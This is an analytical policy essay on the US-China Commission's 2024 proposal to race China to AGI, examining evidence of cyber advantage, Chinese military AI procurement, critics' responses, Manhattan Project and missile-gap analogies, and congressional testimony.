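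Two other passages suggest limits on what China could do. Chinese leaders have tightly controlled strategic assets "such as nuclear weapons and cyber capabilities", which is one reason the commissioners thought they might hesitate to defer to AI in military decisions. The commissioners also reported that experts in both countries expect an adversary to "poison" the data that AI systems use, so that the systems make bad judgments. Such an attack would do more harm to a military that relied heavily on AI. A full argument about cyber advantage would therefore have to weigh the new weaknesses that better AI brings against the new weapons.

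In the closing pages of Chapter 3, the commissioners wrote that AI could change the military balance by improving data analysis, speeding up decisions and making targeting more effective. They raised cyber security at the end of the chapter, but in connection with Chinese batteries rather than AI.

The report's military discussion extends beyond Chapter 3. Chapter 2, USCC's *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs (Year in Review)* (2024), reviews the year's security developments, and Chapter 3 refers readers to Chapter 8 for the PLA's approach to "informationized warfare", or fighting with and over information systems. Still, Congress would naturally look for the case for AGI in the chapter that recommends it.

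The military uses described there don't obviously require AGI either. A drone that recognizes ships needs a good vision system, and a program that predicts engine failures needs maintenance records. Neither has to match people at writing contracts or proving theorems. Evidence that the PLA is buying such tools is good evidence of ordinary military modernization. The United States might reasonably respond with better tools of the same kind, but this evidence does little to show whether either country needs AGI.

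### Eight contracts from 2020

Chapter 3's most concrete evidence on Chinese priorities comes from a CSET study of almost 2,000 contracts that the PLA awarded between April and November 2020. About 6% of them, or 119, appeared directly related to AI. The last column of the table converts the USCC's percentage breakdown into approximate numbers of contracts.

| Use | Share of AI contracts | Approximate number |
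|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 38% | 45 |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 17% | 20 |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 16% | 19 |
| Information and electronic warfare | 7% | 8 |
| Simulation and training | 4% | 5 |
| Automatic target recognition | 4% | 5 |
| Command and control | 4% | 5 |
| Other | 10% | 12 |

The category closest to cyber conflict is information and electronic warfare:

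0.07 × 119 ≈ 8

Electronic warfare includes jamming radar and radio signals, so some or all of these eight contracts may have had nothing to do with breaking into computers. The numbers are also so small that four more contracts in this category would have raised its share from 7% to about 10%.

The commissioners warned that the sample was a "dated snapshot of unclassified procurement" from before ChatGPT's release, when interest in AI was much lower. In a footnote, they said it was unclear whether such a short period reflected the PLA's overall priorities and spending. The figures also count contracts rather than money, so a large project counts the same as a small one.

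Public contracts may also miss much of the activity in cyber operations, because armed forces tend to keep their hacking tools secret and may develop them internally or through intelligence agencies. The eight contracts are therefore poor evidence either that China was neglecting AI for cyber attack or that it was racing ahead. They can show that in 2020 the PLA's public AI purchases were mostly for vehicles, surveillance and maintenance. CSET found that the US military was concentrating on similar uses.

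### Cyber risks from batteries and quantum computers

Chapter 3's explicit cyber arguments concern Chinese hardware and quantum computers. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argued that Chinese-made batteries in the American electrical grid could let China spy on the grid or disrupt it. In the worst case, an attack could black out industrial areas or financial centers. Singleton admitted that it is "challenging to ascertain the precise likelihood" of this. In 2023, after members of Congress raised concerns, a utility disconnected Chinese batteries at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base.

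The commissioners also cited the September 2024 explosions of Hezbollah members' devices in Lebanon. They acknowledged that the context was unique, but thought the attack showed that an enemy could prepare remote sabotage in advance and carry it out all at once.

This cyber threat claim has a clear mechanism, since a manufacturer that services a battery remotely may be able to misuse the connection. The commissioners proposed a remedy that fits the threat well, asking Congress to consider restricting or banning remotely serviced or monitored energy equipment from Chinese-controlled companies. They also wanted planned rules on internet-connected vehicles to cover appliances, industrial machinery and other connected devices.

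The commission's clearest claim about cyber advantage concerns quantum technology. It wrote that the country that leads in this technology will be able to protect its own communications and break its adversaries' encryption. In January 2023, a group of Chinese scientists claimed to have a method for breaking RSA, a widely used form of encryption. The commission quoted Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas, who called their article one of the most misleading papers on quantum computing he had seen in 25 years. It also cited an expert estimate that uses such as decryption were unlikely to arrive before 2030.

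The analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 call for this kind of treatment, in which readers learn what the advantage would be, when it might arrive, how strong the evidence is and who disputes it. The commissioners offered nothing comparable for AGI. They didn't explain how it would change cyber conflict, estimate when it might do so, or discuss what would follow if China acquired it a year later.

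### Lovely's criticisms

On the day the report was released, the journalist Garrison Lovely published *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024). He objected mainly that the commissioners had offered no evidence that China was trying to build AGI, although one of them told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". He found only a few mentions of AGI in the report, all in the passages that recommend racing to build it.

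Chapter 3 supports his claim. After the recommendation, the term doesn't appear again in the AI section or in the closing pages. This is the most damaging criticism, because the recommendation has almost no connection to the research around it. The mismatch added to the suspicion that some commissioners had inserted the idea late, perhaps to see how people in Washington would react. That is plausible but unproven, and all 12 members approved the text.

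Lovely also cited China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which set a target of one trillion yuan for the size of the country's AI industry, or about $190 billion in 2024 dollars by his estimate. A commercial forecast already expected the Chinese AI market to reach $155 billion by 2030. Lovely took these numbers as a sign of normal industrial ambitions rather than a bid for AGI, though he did not claim that China wasn't rushing to build it. A target for the size of an industry is weak evidence about its most advanced research, since a government could set a modest market goal and still fund a secret laboratory.

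The technical errors are mostly minor. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed; the original ChatGPT ran on a model called GPT-3.5. Lovely wrote that this mistake occurs several times, but it appears once in Chapter 3's AI section. He was also right that the commissioners called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model" and wrote that generative models "can transmit algorithms into text", which is meaningless. He didn't mention that the commissioners listed 33, 28 and 22 overseas data center clusters for three Chinese cloud companies but gave the total as 81 instead of 83, or that they placed a Chinese military unit in "Fuzhou Province", although Fuzhou is a city.

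Lovely made a mistake of his own when he wrote that the full report has 344 endnotes, since Chapter 3 alone has 626. The error matters to his argument because his subtitle called the evidence "threadbare". The evidence is plentiful on chips, computing power and Chinese industrial policy, and threadbare only on AGI, the subject of the recommendation.

He later added a comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who asked what the United States would do with its lead if it reached AGI a year or two before China. Gwern suggested several possibilities, including massive hacking to subvert China's AI programs, or doing nothing and enjoying the economic growth until China caught up.

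The hacking option is essentially the cyber dominance claim. If it worked, the leader could make a short lead last by keeping its rival from ever finishing. But the hacking would also be an attack on a nuclear-armed country, which might retaliate or move its research onto isolated networks. The commissioners neither proposed such an attack nor explained how else a lead of a year or two would bring lasting security.

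Gwern also relayed impressions from Steve Hsu, whom he described as a longtime China hawk. After meetings in Shanghai and Beijing, Hsu reported that people there had little interest in an AI arms race and expected to copy any important breakthrough within a few years. This account is secondhand and anecdotal, so it can't establish what the Chinese government intends. But it describes a plausible alternative to a Chinese race for AGI, and the commissioners should have considered it.

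### A defense of the commissioners

The commissioners could fairly reply that policy can't always wait for proof. A secret Chinese AGI program would leave few traces in public sources, and by the time outsiders had firm evidence of one, it might be too late for the United States to respond. Their case also doesn't depend on cyber power alone, since they expected AI to affect economic growth and conventional warfare too.

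The Commission had good evidence that Chinese companies can close a technological gap. The United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology in May 2019, and Western critics dismissed the phone operating system that the company developed in response. Five years later it ran on more than 900 million devices. China's share of the most elite AI researchers rose from less than 3% in 2019 to 12% in 2022, while the American share fell from 65% to 57%. A lead of one or two years could disappear quickly at that rate. But Huawei recovered despite the restrictions, so its example also gives reason to doubt that any lead would last, including one won by a national program.

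China's record on arms control also gives the commissioners some support. Beijing attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain and discussed AI risks with American officials in Geneva in May 2024. But it did not support a US-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and in a 2021 position paper it kept open the option of using AI for "legitimate national defense capabilities". Anyone who prefers an agreement with China to a race has to explain why Beijing would accept limits it has so far avoided. However, this record shows an interest in military AI broadly, not in AGI or a decisive cyber weapon.

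The classified briefings and annex are the hardest part of the defense to assess because outsiders can't inspect them. The USCC transmittal letter gives examples of briefing topics, including Europe's views on China, Taiwan's priorities under its new president, and China's overhead surveillance capabilities. AI and cyber conflict are not among the examples, but the commissioners may still have heard a great deal about both.

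Such evidence could change the assessment considerably. An intercepted budget for a Chinese AGI laboratory, for example, would support the commissioners' case more than all 626 endnotes. But readers can't give much weight to evidence that may not exist. The commissioners could have said in a sentence or two, without revealing secrets, how likely they thought it was that China was pursuing AGI and how confident they were.

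## First-mover claims and historical analogies

The US-China Commission's 2024 report recommends a race to AGI without explaining what the winner would gain or how long the gain would last. In public, commissioners Jacob Helberg and Michael Kuiken argued that being first would bring a strategic advantage, and Kuiken and a third commissioner, Randall Schriver, described how the government might try to be first.

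### What the commissioners said

On the day the commission released the report, Helberg told Reuters that the countries "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often shift the global balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI" (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). He had been giving similar warnings for at least a year. *There's a 'tech war' brewing between the U.S. and China* (Daniel, 2023) described his forecast of a contest that would split the world into two camps.

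At the time, Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a data analysis company that sells software to the US government. Palantir could gain from more federal spending on AI, so his job is relevant, though it doesn't make his claims false. He also has a master's degree in cybersecurity risk and strategy, according to CNAS's *Jacob Helberg*, and spent four years on Google's efforts against foreign interference. Despite this background, neither of his statements to Reuters contains a cyber argument.

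Kuiken made the stronger claim, saying at the report's release that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got to AGI first, according to The Washington Times (2024). Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer had appointed him to the commission. Kuiken had spent more than 12 years on the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee and had worked on cyber incidents, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Michael Kuiken*.

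In February 2025, Axios interviewed Kuiken and Schriver, who was then vice chair. Kuiken seems to have brought the proposal to the commission himself, since he described what he had told his colleagues "when I put this idea on the table". He told them to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, which doesn't address whether anyone could control it. Schriver said that complacency worried him more than light regulation.

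At an event in May 2025, Kuiken estimated that the program would cost $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, The Washington Times (2025) reported. He dismissed the fear of setting off an arms race, saying an AI arms race was already under way.

None of these news reports quotes a commissioner on cyber conflict. The Axios interview is a condensed excerpt and the other stories are short, so the commissioners may have raised it in remarks that reporters left out. But the coverage presented their case as a general argument about national power, without explaining what AGI would do to computer networks. By April 2026, Schriver had become the commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026).

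### How long a lead would last

Helberg's historical claim is reasonable, and he hedged it with "can often", but it is about countries that *exploit* new technology, while the commission wanted the United States to *acquire* it first. A country can invent a technology that a rival then puts to better use. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar point about AGI, that a state might gain more from spreading it through the economy than from leading its development. Helberg's argument is therefore at least as good a reason to adopt AI widely as to race for AGI.

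Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead is militarily decisive only if two conditions hold. The new system must bring a very fast or sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. It must also undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. They apply these conditions to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks, and think the case for AGI is weaker.

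The best argument for a lasting lead is that AI could speed up AI research. Suppose the leader is one year ahead and its new systems make research ten times faster. By the time the rival gets the same speedup a year later, the leader has made ten years of progress at the old rate, and the rival stays that far behind. If AI makes research only 50% faster, the gap is only a year and a half of progress at the old rate. Kuiken's use of "perpetual" depends on something like the first case, but he gave no estimate of the speedup.

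Theft and imitation would shorten a lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the company Gladstone AI, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Gladstone relied on interviews with laboratory staff, intelligence officers and others, which outsiders can't easily check. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more cautious but agrees that companies protect their algorithmic secrets poorly, and adds that open models help other countries catch up.

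Recent experience also suggests that leads in AI are short-lived. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and drew $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. These advantages did not produce a lasting gap in capability, partly because models became more efficient to run. In the roughly two years before October 2024, the price of processing a million tokens (small pieces of text) fell about 280-fold, from $20 to seven cents. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives more weight to the American lead in computing power, but accepts that most technical advances soon spread to the other country or get stolen.

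A lead could still last after AGI, because AI research might then speed up in a way it hasn't before, but the commissioners needed to argue that it would. In Chapter 3 they discussed chips, open models and cloud access, which all affect how long a lead lasts, but they didn't connect them to AGI. Their AGI recommendation provides money and priority but doesn't mention security. If Gladstone is right about the laboratories, a crash program without much better security could help China build AGI too.

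A lead in cyber attack can also erode with use, because each time an attacker exploits a hidden software flaw, defenders have a chance to find and repair it. But a better AI could keep finding new flaws, so the advantage might last as long as the AI stayed ahead. Direct tests of American and Chinese models on cyber tasks could measure how large that lead is in practice.

### What to do with a one-year lead

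Gwern Branwen had suggested mass hacking as one use for a one-year lead in AI. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, he adds that the United States could ask the United Nations to ban rival systems and bomb any that China built anyway, or buy China off by licensing its AGI to it. He thinks governments would avoid the drastic options and settle for something easier, and so gain nothing lasting from winning.

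Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published the strongest answer in June 2024, before Gwern asked. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000, with a lead he puts at 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would match the Gulf War gap, but a one-year lead would fall well short.

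Aschenbrenner separately suggests that a lead of only months could be decisive if it brought "superhuman hacking abilities that could shut down pre-superintelligence militaries". A new generation of weapons takes time to build, even with good designs, whereas a state could use hacking tools almost at once because they are software. This claim of cyber dominance is far more explicit than anything the commissioners said. But he calls it merely plausible, and doesn't explain how the attackers would get into isolated networks or stop a nuclear power from retaliating.

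He also suggests using part of a lead for safety. A country two years ahead could pause for six months to check that its systems were under control, while a country two months ahead would feel forced to keep going. The leading country could then set safety rules for everyone else, as he says the United States did with nuclear nonproliferation. This is a better reply to Gwern because it gives the winner a use for its lead other than attack. However, it depends on a government being willing to slow down in the middle of a race and on China accepting American rules.

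Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt both requirements. They also object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman develop this objection from the racers' own premises, arguing that if superintelligence would cancel China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would have good reason to attack American data centers before the project was finished, possibly by cyber means. A cyber advantage that took effect before AGI could therefore help the side that was behind.

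The nearest precedent for Gwern's hacking example is Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges and that security researchers discovered in 2010. It was a small operation against a much weaker country, and it delayed Iran's nuclear program but didn't end it. Superhuman hacking might achieve more, but a larger campaign against China would also be much harder to hide.

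No sensible government publishes its war plans, and the commissioners may have discussed such plans in private. But they were publicly asking Congress for an expensive program, and they could have described its purpose in general terms without revealing an operation.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

The Manhattan Project began with fear of a German atomic bomb. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working toward one. The fear was reasonable, because German scientists had split the uranium atom and did start a weapons project. But in 1942 the German army gave up hope of having a bomb in time for the war and scaled back its role. In late 1944, American investigators learned how little the Germans had achieved, but the Manhattan Project continued.

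A program to beat China therefore needs to keep checking whether China is racing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any such project devote significant intelligence resources to this question. Analysts could track the electricity that Chinese data centers use, follow chip smuggling, and keep lists of important researchers. The paper notes that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past. Kuiken, by contrast, advises assuming that China's best work is "behind the curtain." He deserves credit for stating this assumption openly, as analysts are expected to do under Intelligence Community Directive 203. But it is very hard to test, because anyone who holds it can take a weak Chinese model as a sign that a better one is hidden.

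The wartime project also had a well-defined product. By 1942, physicists knew roughly what they needed, and the test in New Mexico in July 1945 left no dispute that they had built it. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) argues that the basic science of AGI was much less mature than nuclear physics had been just before the Manhattan Project. AI has advanced enormously since then, so the paper's assessment of progress is out of date, but AGI still lacks an agreed definition. According to Rendall and colleagues, many experts now expect AGI within a decade, while a few say it has already arrived.

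Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, suggests in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* that AGI may be less like a bomb than like electricity or the computer, which every modern military needs but nobody thinks of as a weapon. A "Manhattan Project for electricity" sounds absurd because the benefits of electricity come from thousands of separate uses. This objection is strong for most of the military uses in Chapter 3 but weaker for cyber attack, where a single system that found flaws better than anyone else might work much like a weapon.

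On state control, Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had worked through contracts with industry. Companies such as DuPont did build and run major plants, but Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* points out that the government planned, scheduled and coordinated the work in detail, and that the AGI race has no equivalent. In AI, private companies have the experts, the equipment and most of the money. The wartime project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion today, so Kuiken's upper estimate would fund an effort of similar size, but it is only a little over a quarter of the private money that went into American AI in 2024. The bomb would not have been built without the government, whereas a federal AGI program would have to offer something that companies weren't already paying for, such as better security.

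Secrecy is harder to compare. The wartime government hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. The US-China Commission made its proposal in a public report, so Beijing could see what to expect if Congress agreed. A speaker in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* notes that nuclear programs need enrichment plants and leave radiological traces, while AGI needs only computing power, electricity and expertise. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would probably be too big to hide. Both could be right, since a satellite can photograph a huge data center without showing what runs inside it. A rival might then fear the project without learning enough about it to be reassured.

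The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years, from July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. American intelligence had expected it to last longer, and a CIA memorandum dated three weeks after the test, before analysts had confirmed it, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. This error supports Kuiken's case, because it shows that the agencies can misjudge a rival's progress by years. But the monopoly's short duration counts against a "perpetual" advantage. The monopoly also gave the United States less influence than it might have hoped for, since the Soviet Union strengthened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin during those years.

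### The missile gap

Critics of the commission cite a different Cold War precedent, the Gaither report. A panel of private citizens gave this secret report on the country's defenses to President Eisenhower in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The panel was named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither of the Ford Foundation, and, like the US-China Commission, it could only advise. It warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), leaving American bombers almost completely vulnerable on the ground. It proposed about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, more than half of it for fallout shelters.

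Newspapers soon had the gist of the report, and politicians spoke of a "missile gap". Now-declassified intelligence estimates show how the numbers changed.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 at the latest, and perhaps 500 missiles two or three years later |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in missiles, and won. President Eisenhower had doubted this "missile gap", partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes that he couldn't reveal. Satellite photographs later helped to settle the matter. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* points out that the Soviet Union had about four intercontinental ballistic missiles in 1961, when the United States had dozens.

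The missile gap comparison is most useful as a warning against inferring what a rival is doing from what it could do. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM in 1957, but early estimates were wrong because they projected how many it could build. China can train advanced AI models, but anyone who concludes from this that Beijing has a secret AGI program is making the same inference. Claims of a gap can also benefit the people who make them. Garrison Lovely, who wrote the critique, noticed that OpenAI's chief lobbyist had begun to warn of a "compute gap".

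The comparison fails in other ways. The missile gap was a claim that the United States had fallen behind, while the commission said the country was ahead in AI and could lose its lead. Soviet leaders also encouraged the error by boasting about their missiles. Satellites could eventually count launchers, but no photograph can show how capable an AI model is or what its owners intend. A mistake about Chinese AGI could therefore last much longer than the missile gap did. Americans could also underestimate their rival, as the surprise of 1949 shows.

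### Was China pursuing AGI?

In November 2024, Helberg said that China was racing, and Lovely replied that the commission's report contained no evidence of it. The dispute is partly hard to settle because "China" can mean its companies or its government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had said in an interview that summer that AGI was the company's goal, so at least one Chinese company was openly pursuing it, but that doesn't show that the government had an AGI program.

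People have cited Steve Hsu's account of his meetings in China, mostly through Gwern's summary, as evidence that China wasn't racing toward AGI. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower*, a forum discussion, quotes Hsu at length, and his own words are less reassuring than the summary. He said that people he met were confident China would not "fall way behind in the race for AGI or ASI [artificial superintelligence]". He also described national plans to build data centers, power them and make the chips for them. This isn't evidence of a crash program, but it sounds like a government that is interested in AGI and wants to stay close to the leader.

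In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model whose quality surprised many Americans. Schriver told Axios that the timing was helpful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. In *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, an online debate later that year, the opening post accused people worried about AI risk of underestimating China. Lovely replied that DeepSeek had matched existing capabilities more than advanced them, and that one strong company did not amount to a national race. He conceded that DeepSeek had probably made the Communist Party more interested in AGI. Asked what would change his mind, he suggested a dramatic step such as concentrating large amounts of computing power in state-owned or state-contracted projects.

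Lovely's test is good because outsiders could observe at least some of the signs. It may be too strict, though, since a government could push hard for AGI through subsidies and pressure on several companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites an announcement by the state-owned Bank of China of one trillion yuan in AI investment, and a Reuters story that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. These reports show that Beijing values its AI industry and wants to protect it, but neither establishes that the government is pursuing AGI.

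In the most recent assessment, from October 2026, Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They judge only China's public statements and behavior, and as a contrary sign they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to discuss superintelligence. They add that the US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China.

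This is moderately good evidence against an open national race and much weaker evidence against a hidden one. It also concerns superintelligence, and a government could want AGI for its economy without seeking superintelligence. Helberg's statement was true of at least one Chinese company in 2024. He offered no public evidence at the time that it was true of the Chinese state, and the evidence that has appeared since does not establish that it was.

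## Expert testimony on AI and cyber power

The US-China Commission questioned experts about Chinese technology at a day-long hearing on February 1, 2024, about nine months before it recommended a race to AGI. Chapter 3 draws on this hearing, so the testimony may help explain the recommendation. Congressional committees have also heard experts on AI and cyber conflict, and sometimes addressed the subject more directly than the commission did.

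### How hearings produce evidence

In Congress, a committee's chair and majority staff choose most of the witnesses, and the minority usually gets to invite at least one. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put two commissioners, Jacob Helberg and Michael Wessel, in charge of its February hearing. Organizers also assign topics. In the hearing transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), Ngor Luong of CSET says the commission asked her to focus on Chinese AI investment and the institutions behind it. A witness like her may not discuss cyber attack simply because she wasn't asked to.

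The title of a hearing often shows what its organizers expect to hear. The commission called its military AI panel "China's Race to Transform its Military Through AI and Quantum". A 2025 Senate hearing was titled *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*, and the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) announced a session on the "AI Arms Race". Witnesses can still argue that there is no race, but the organizers have already framed the discussion around one.

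Each witness submits a written statement and then summarizes it aloud, in about seven minutes at the commission. The written version is usually better evidence. For example, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) included 33 footnotes in his and adapted part of it from a report he published in 2023. But written testimony doesn't necessarily go through the same checks as research. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, notes on its witnesses' statements that testimony is not a research publication, although the statements routinely draw on RAND's reviewed work.

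Questioning is the weakest part of the process. Each member at a hearing gets a few minutes, and nobody has the job of testing what a witness says, whereas a trial lawyer can examine the other side's expert for hours and call a rival expert. Helberg asked Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND whether the PLA saw cognitive warfare, which targets how people think, as a domain of war like land, air, space and sea. Helberg had requested brief answers, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga said "Yes," omitting the caveat from his opening remarks that this was not yet formal doctrine. His written statement also cites a 2020 PLA textbook with a different list of new domains.

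Leading questions can also make a guess sound like a finding. Helberg asked whether ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, might be training a language model on TikTok data. Beauchamp-Mustafaga said he had no specific information. Stokes reasoned that Chinese companies probably were using such data if they could get it. Helberg then asked them to confirm "for the record" that there was a risk. Stokes said yes, and Helberg went on to ask about models that China could repurpose "to kill Americans".

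Stokes recommended restricting China's military AI in a "relatively narrow way". Commissioner Aaron Friedberg asked how that was possible with a technology as general as electricity. Stokes conceded that separating military from commercial AI would be very hard, if not impossible, especially in China.

Members can also send written questions for the record, which give witnesses time to check their facts. Wessel asked Luong how much of a $224 billion venture capital figure came from American investors. She offered to find out, and the published record includes a written response from her. Written answers can come late, however. Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, answered Representative Seth Moulton's question about international norms for military AI eleven weeks after the hearing, when fewer people were likely to be paying attention.

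### The hearing of February 1, 2024

Nine witnesses appeared on three panels, covering Chinese technology products in the United States, military AI and quantum technology, and commercial technologies. Three of the nine spoke mainly about AI.

| Witness | Subject | On AI and cyber operations | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Stokes, CNAS | Military AI | China probably already uses AI for some cyber operations and will get better at it | Constrain China's military AI, improve US systems, shape international rules, talk with China, gather more intelligence |
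| Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, RAND | AI in influence operations | The PLA could use generative AI to spread propaganda through fake accounts | Label AI content, publish intelligence on election interference, learn from Taiwan, explore an agreement with China |
| Ngor Luong, CSET | Commercial AI and investment | No claim in her opening statement | Assess Chinese technology more accurately, redraw the limits on US investment, coordinate with allies |

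None of the three mentioned AGI or proposed a crash program in their opening statements, and no commissioner asked the military AI panel about either. Michael Kuiken, who seems to have brought the AGI proposal to the commission, is not among the seven commissioners listed in the transcript. This makes it somewhat more likely that the idea came up late in the year, which would explain why the hearing offers so little support for it.

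Helberg came closest to the later argument. In his opening statement, he described AI as "a factory for intelligence" that could find a cyber exploit, predict a chess move or locate tanks in a satellite image. Hacking was one example among several, and he didn't claim it would decide a war. His main argument was economic. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if it became equally productive per person, its economy could be four times as large and its military perhaps four times as big. He concluded that "parity means the West is losing" and that the country should aim for dominance in technology. This argument supports seeking a lead in productivity across the whole economy, which a cyber weapon would not provide.

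Stokes made the most serious cyber argument of the day, starting from a Chinese concept called "multidomain precision warfare". American forces get much of their strength from the networks that connect them, so the PLA hopes to attack weak points in those networks instead of fighting ship to ship. Targets could include internet and satellite links, radio communications and supply systems. The concept depends on AI because finding weak points during a battle requires processing information faster than people can.

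He then described three levels at which China might use AI in command, control and communications, the systems through which commanders follow a battle and give orders. At the first level, where he considered the technology "relatively mature", AI improves the cyber tools that disrupt an opponent's command systems. At the second, it helps direct drones and artillery and plan operations. At the third, it informs decisions by political leaders, who he thought would hesitate to rely on it in the near future.

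Stokes's account gives a clear mechanism for a cyber advantage, and nothing in it requires AGI. The Chinese concept aims to neutralize American strengths by cutting the links between forces, which points toward cyber dominance. But a military concept is evidence of what planners hope to do, and the PLA could also cut many of those links with jammers or missiles.

His evidence for the cyber part was thin. He gave no source for his judgment that the technology was mature, and the nearest footnote cites a US government guide that classifies techniques for attacking AI systems and isn't evidence that China uses them. But he acknowledged these limits, telling the commissioners that secrecy surrounds China's military AI, that satellites can't photograph software, and that public information about systems in actual use was sparse. His statement that China "likely" used AI for cyber operations was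 an informed estimate, and he worded it that way.

Stokes also explained how the PLA could fail. It lacked trained people, and export controls could hold back its technology. The rising cost of maintaining ships and aircraft might leave less money for AI, and corruption might waste some of it. Commanders serving alongside political commissars might not want to trust a system whose behavior they couldn't predict. The Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for space, cyber and electromagnetic warfare, seemed to control most of the military's AI development and might be reluctant to share it. That could slow the spread of AI through the PLA, although it would also keep the technology in the same branch as the military's hackers.

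Stokes wrote that any revolution AI might bring to warfare was still in its infancy, "if it happens at all." But he warned that Chinese secrecy could someday lead to a strategic surprise, which gives some support to Kuiken's later advice to assume the worst. Stokes wanted to address this danger by learning more, and suggested that Congress require a section on military AI in the Pentagon's annual report on the PLA, along with briefings for the relevant committees.

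Luong also asked for "accurate, evidence-based assessments" of Chinese technology, according to CSET's summary of her testimony. She testified that the Chinese government saw AI as a field of international competition and wanted a first-mover advantage. But she also cited an estimate that the supply of AI workers met only 10% of demand, and reported that fundraising by the state's guidance funds had fallen 35% in 2022. Neither set of facts is strong evidence about cyber weapons. Two of the three AI witnesses thought the government needed better information about China's capabilities. The commission recommended a race in November without waiting for that information.

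When Beauchamp-Mustafaga called one danger theoretical, Wessel replied that theoretical risks soon become real ones: "if we can think of it, they have thought of it." He added that the Chinese were probably putting it into practice. Someone designing defenses can sensibly assume this, because they have to prepare for attacks that may never come. But treating the assumption as evidence of what China is doing repeats the mistake behind the missile gap.

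Chapter 3 has no subsection on offensive cyber operations, although Stokes had given the commissioners enough material for one. They included a subsection on influence operations, the subject of Beauchamp-Mustafaga's testimony.

### Influence operations and network attack

Despite the name, "cyber-enabled influence operations" don't require breaking into a computer. An operation might use thousands of fake social media accounts to persuade voters in Taiwan that their army can't win a war. Influence operations and network attacks therefore need different defenses, such as labels on AI-generated posts for the first and better software security for the second.

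Beauchamp-Mustafaga argued that generative AI makes propaganda more authentic, cheaper to produce in bulk and harder to detect. He had surveyed Chinese military writings and found researchers who recognized these benefits. One of them, Li Bicheng, had been working on a system for influencing online opinion since at least 2016. Another group had trained a model on Twitter posts by American officials whose views on China were known, and the model predicted other politicians' views of the country. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought this could be a step toward election interference. He had reason to think the PLA could use generative AI in its influence operations, but "no direct evidence" that it was doing so.

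In answer to a question about labeling AI content, he said that "offense has the advantage", meaning that such content is easier to generate than to detect. The remark could be mistaken for expert evidence that AI favors attackers over defenders in cyber conflict, a separate question that nobody on the panel tried to settle.

His testimony also complicates the argument for a race. Chinese military researchers feared that the United States would use generative AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule, and some called for influence operations in response to what they believed Americans were already doing. He therefore suggested that Congress commission an independent assessment of whether US information operations did more good than harm. If his reading of the Chinese texts is right, more American operations could lead to more Chinese ones.

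### Cyber advantage before Congress

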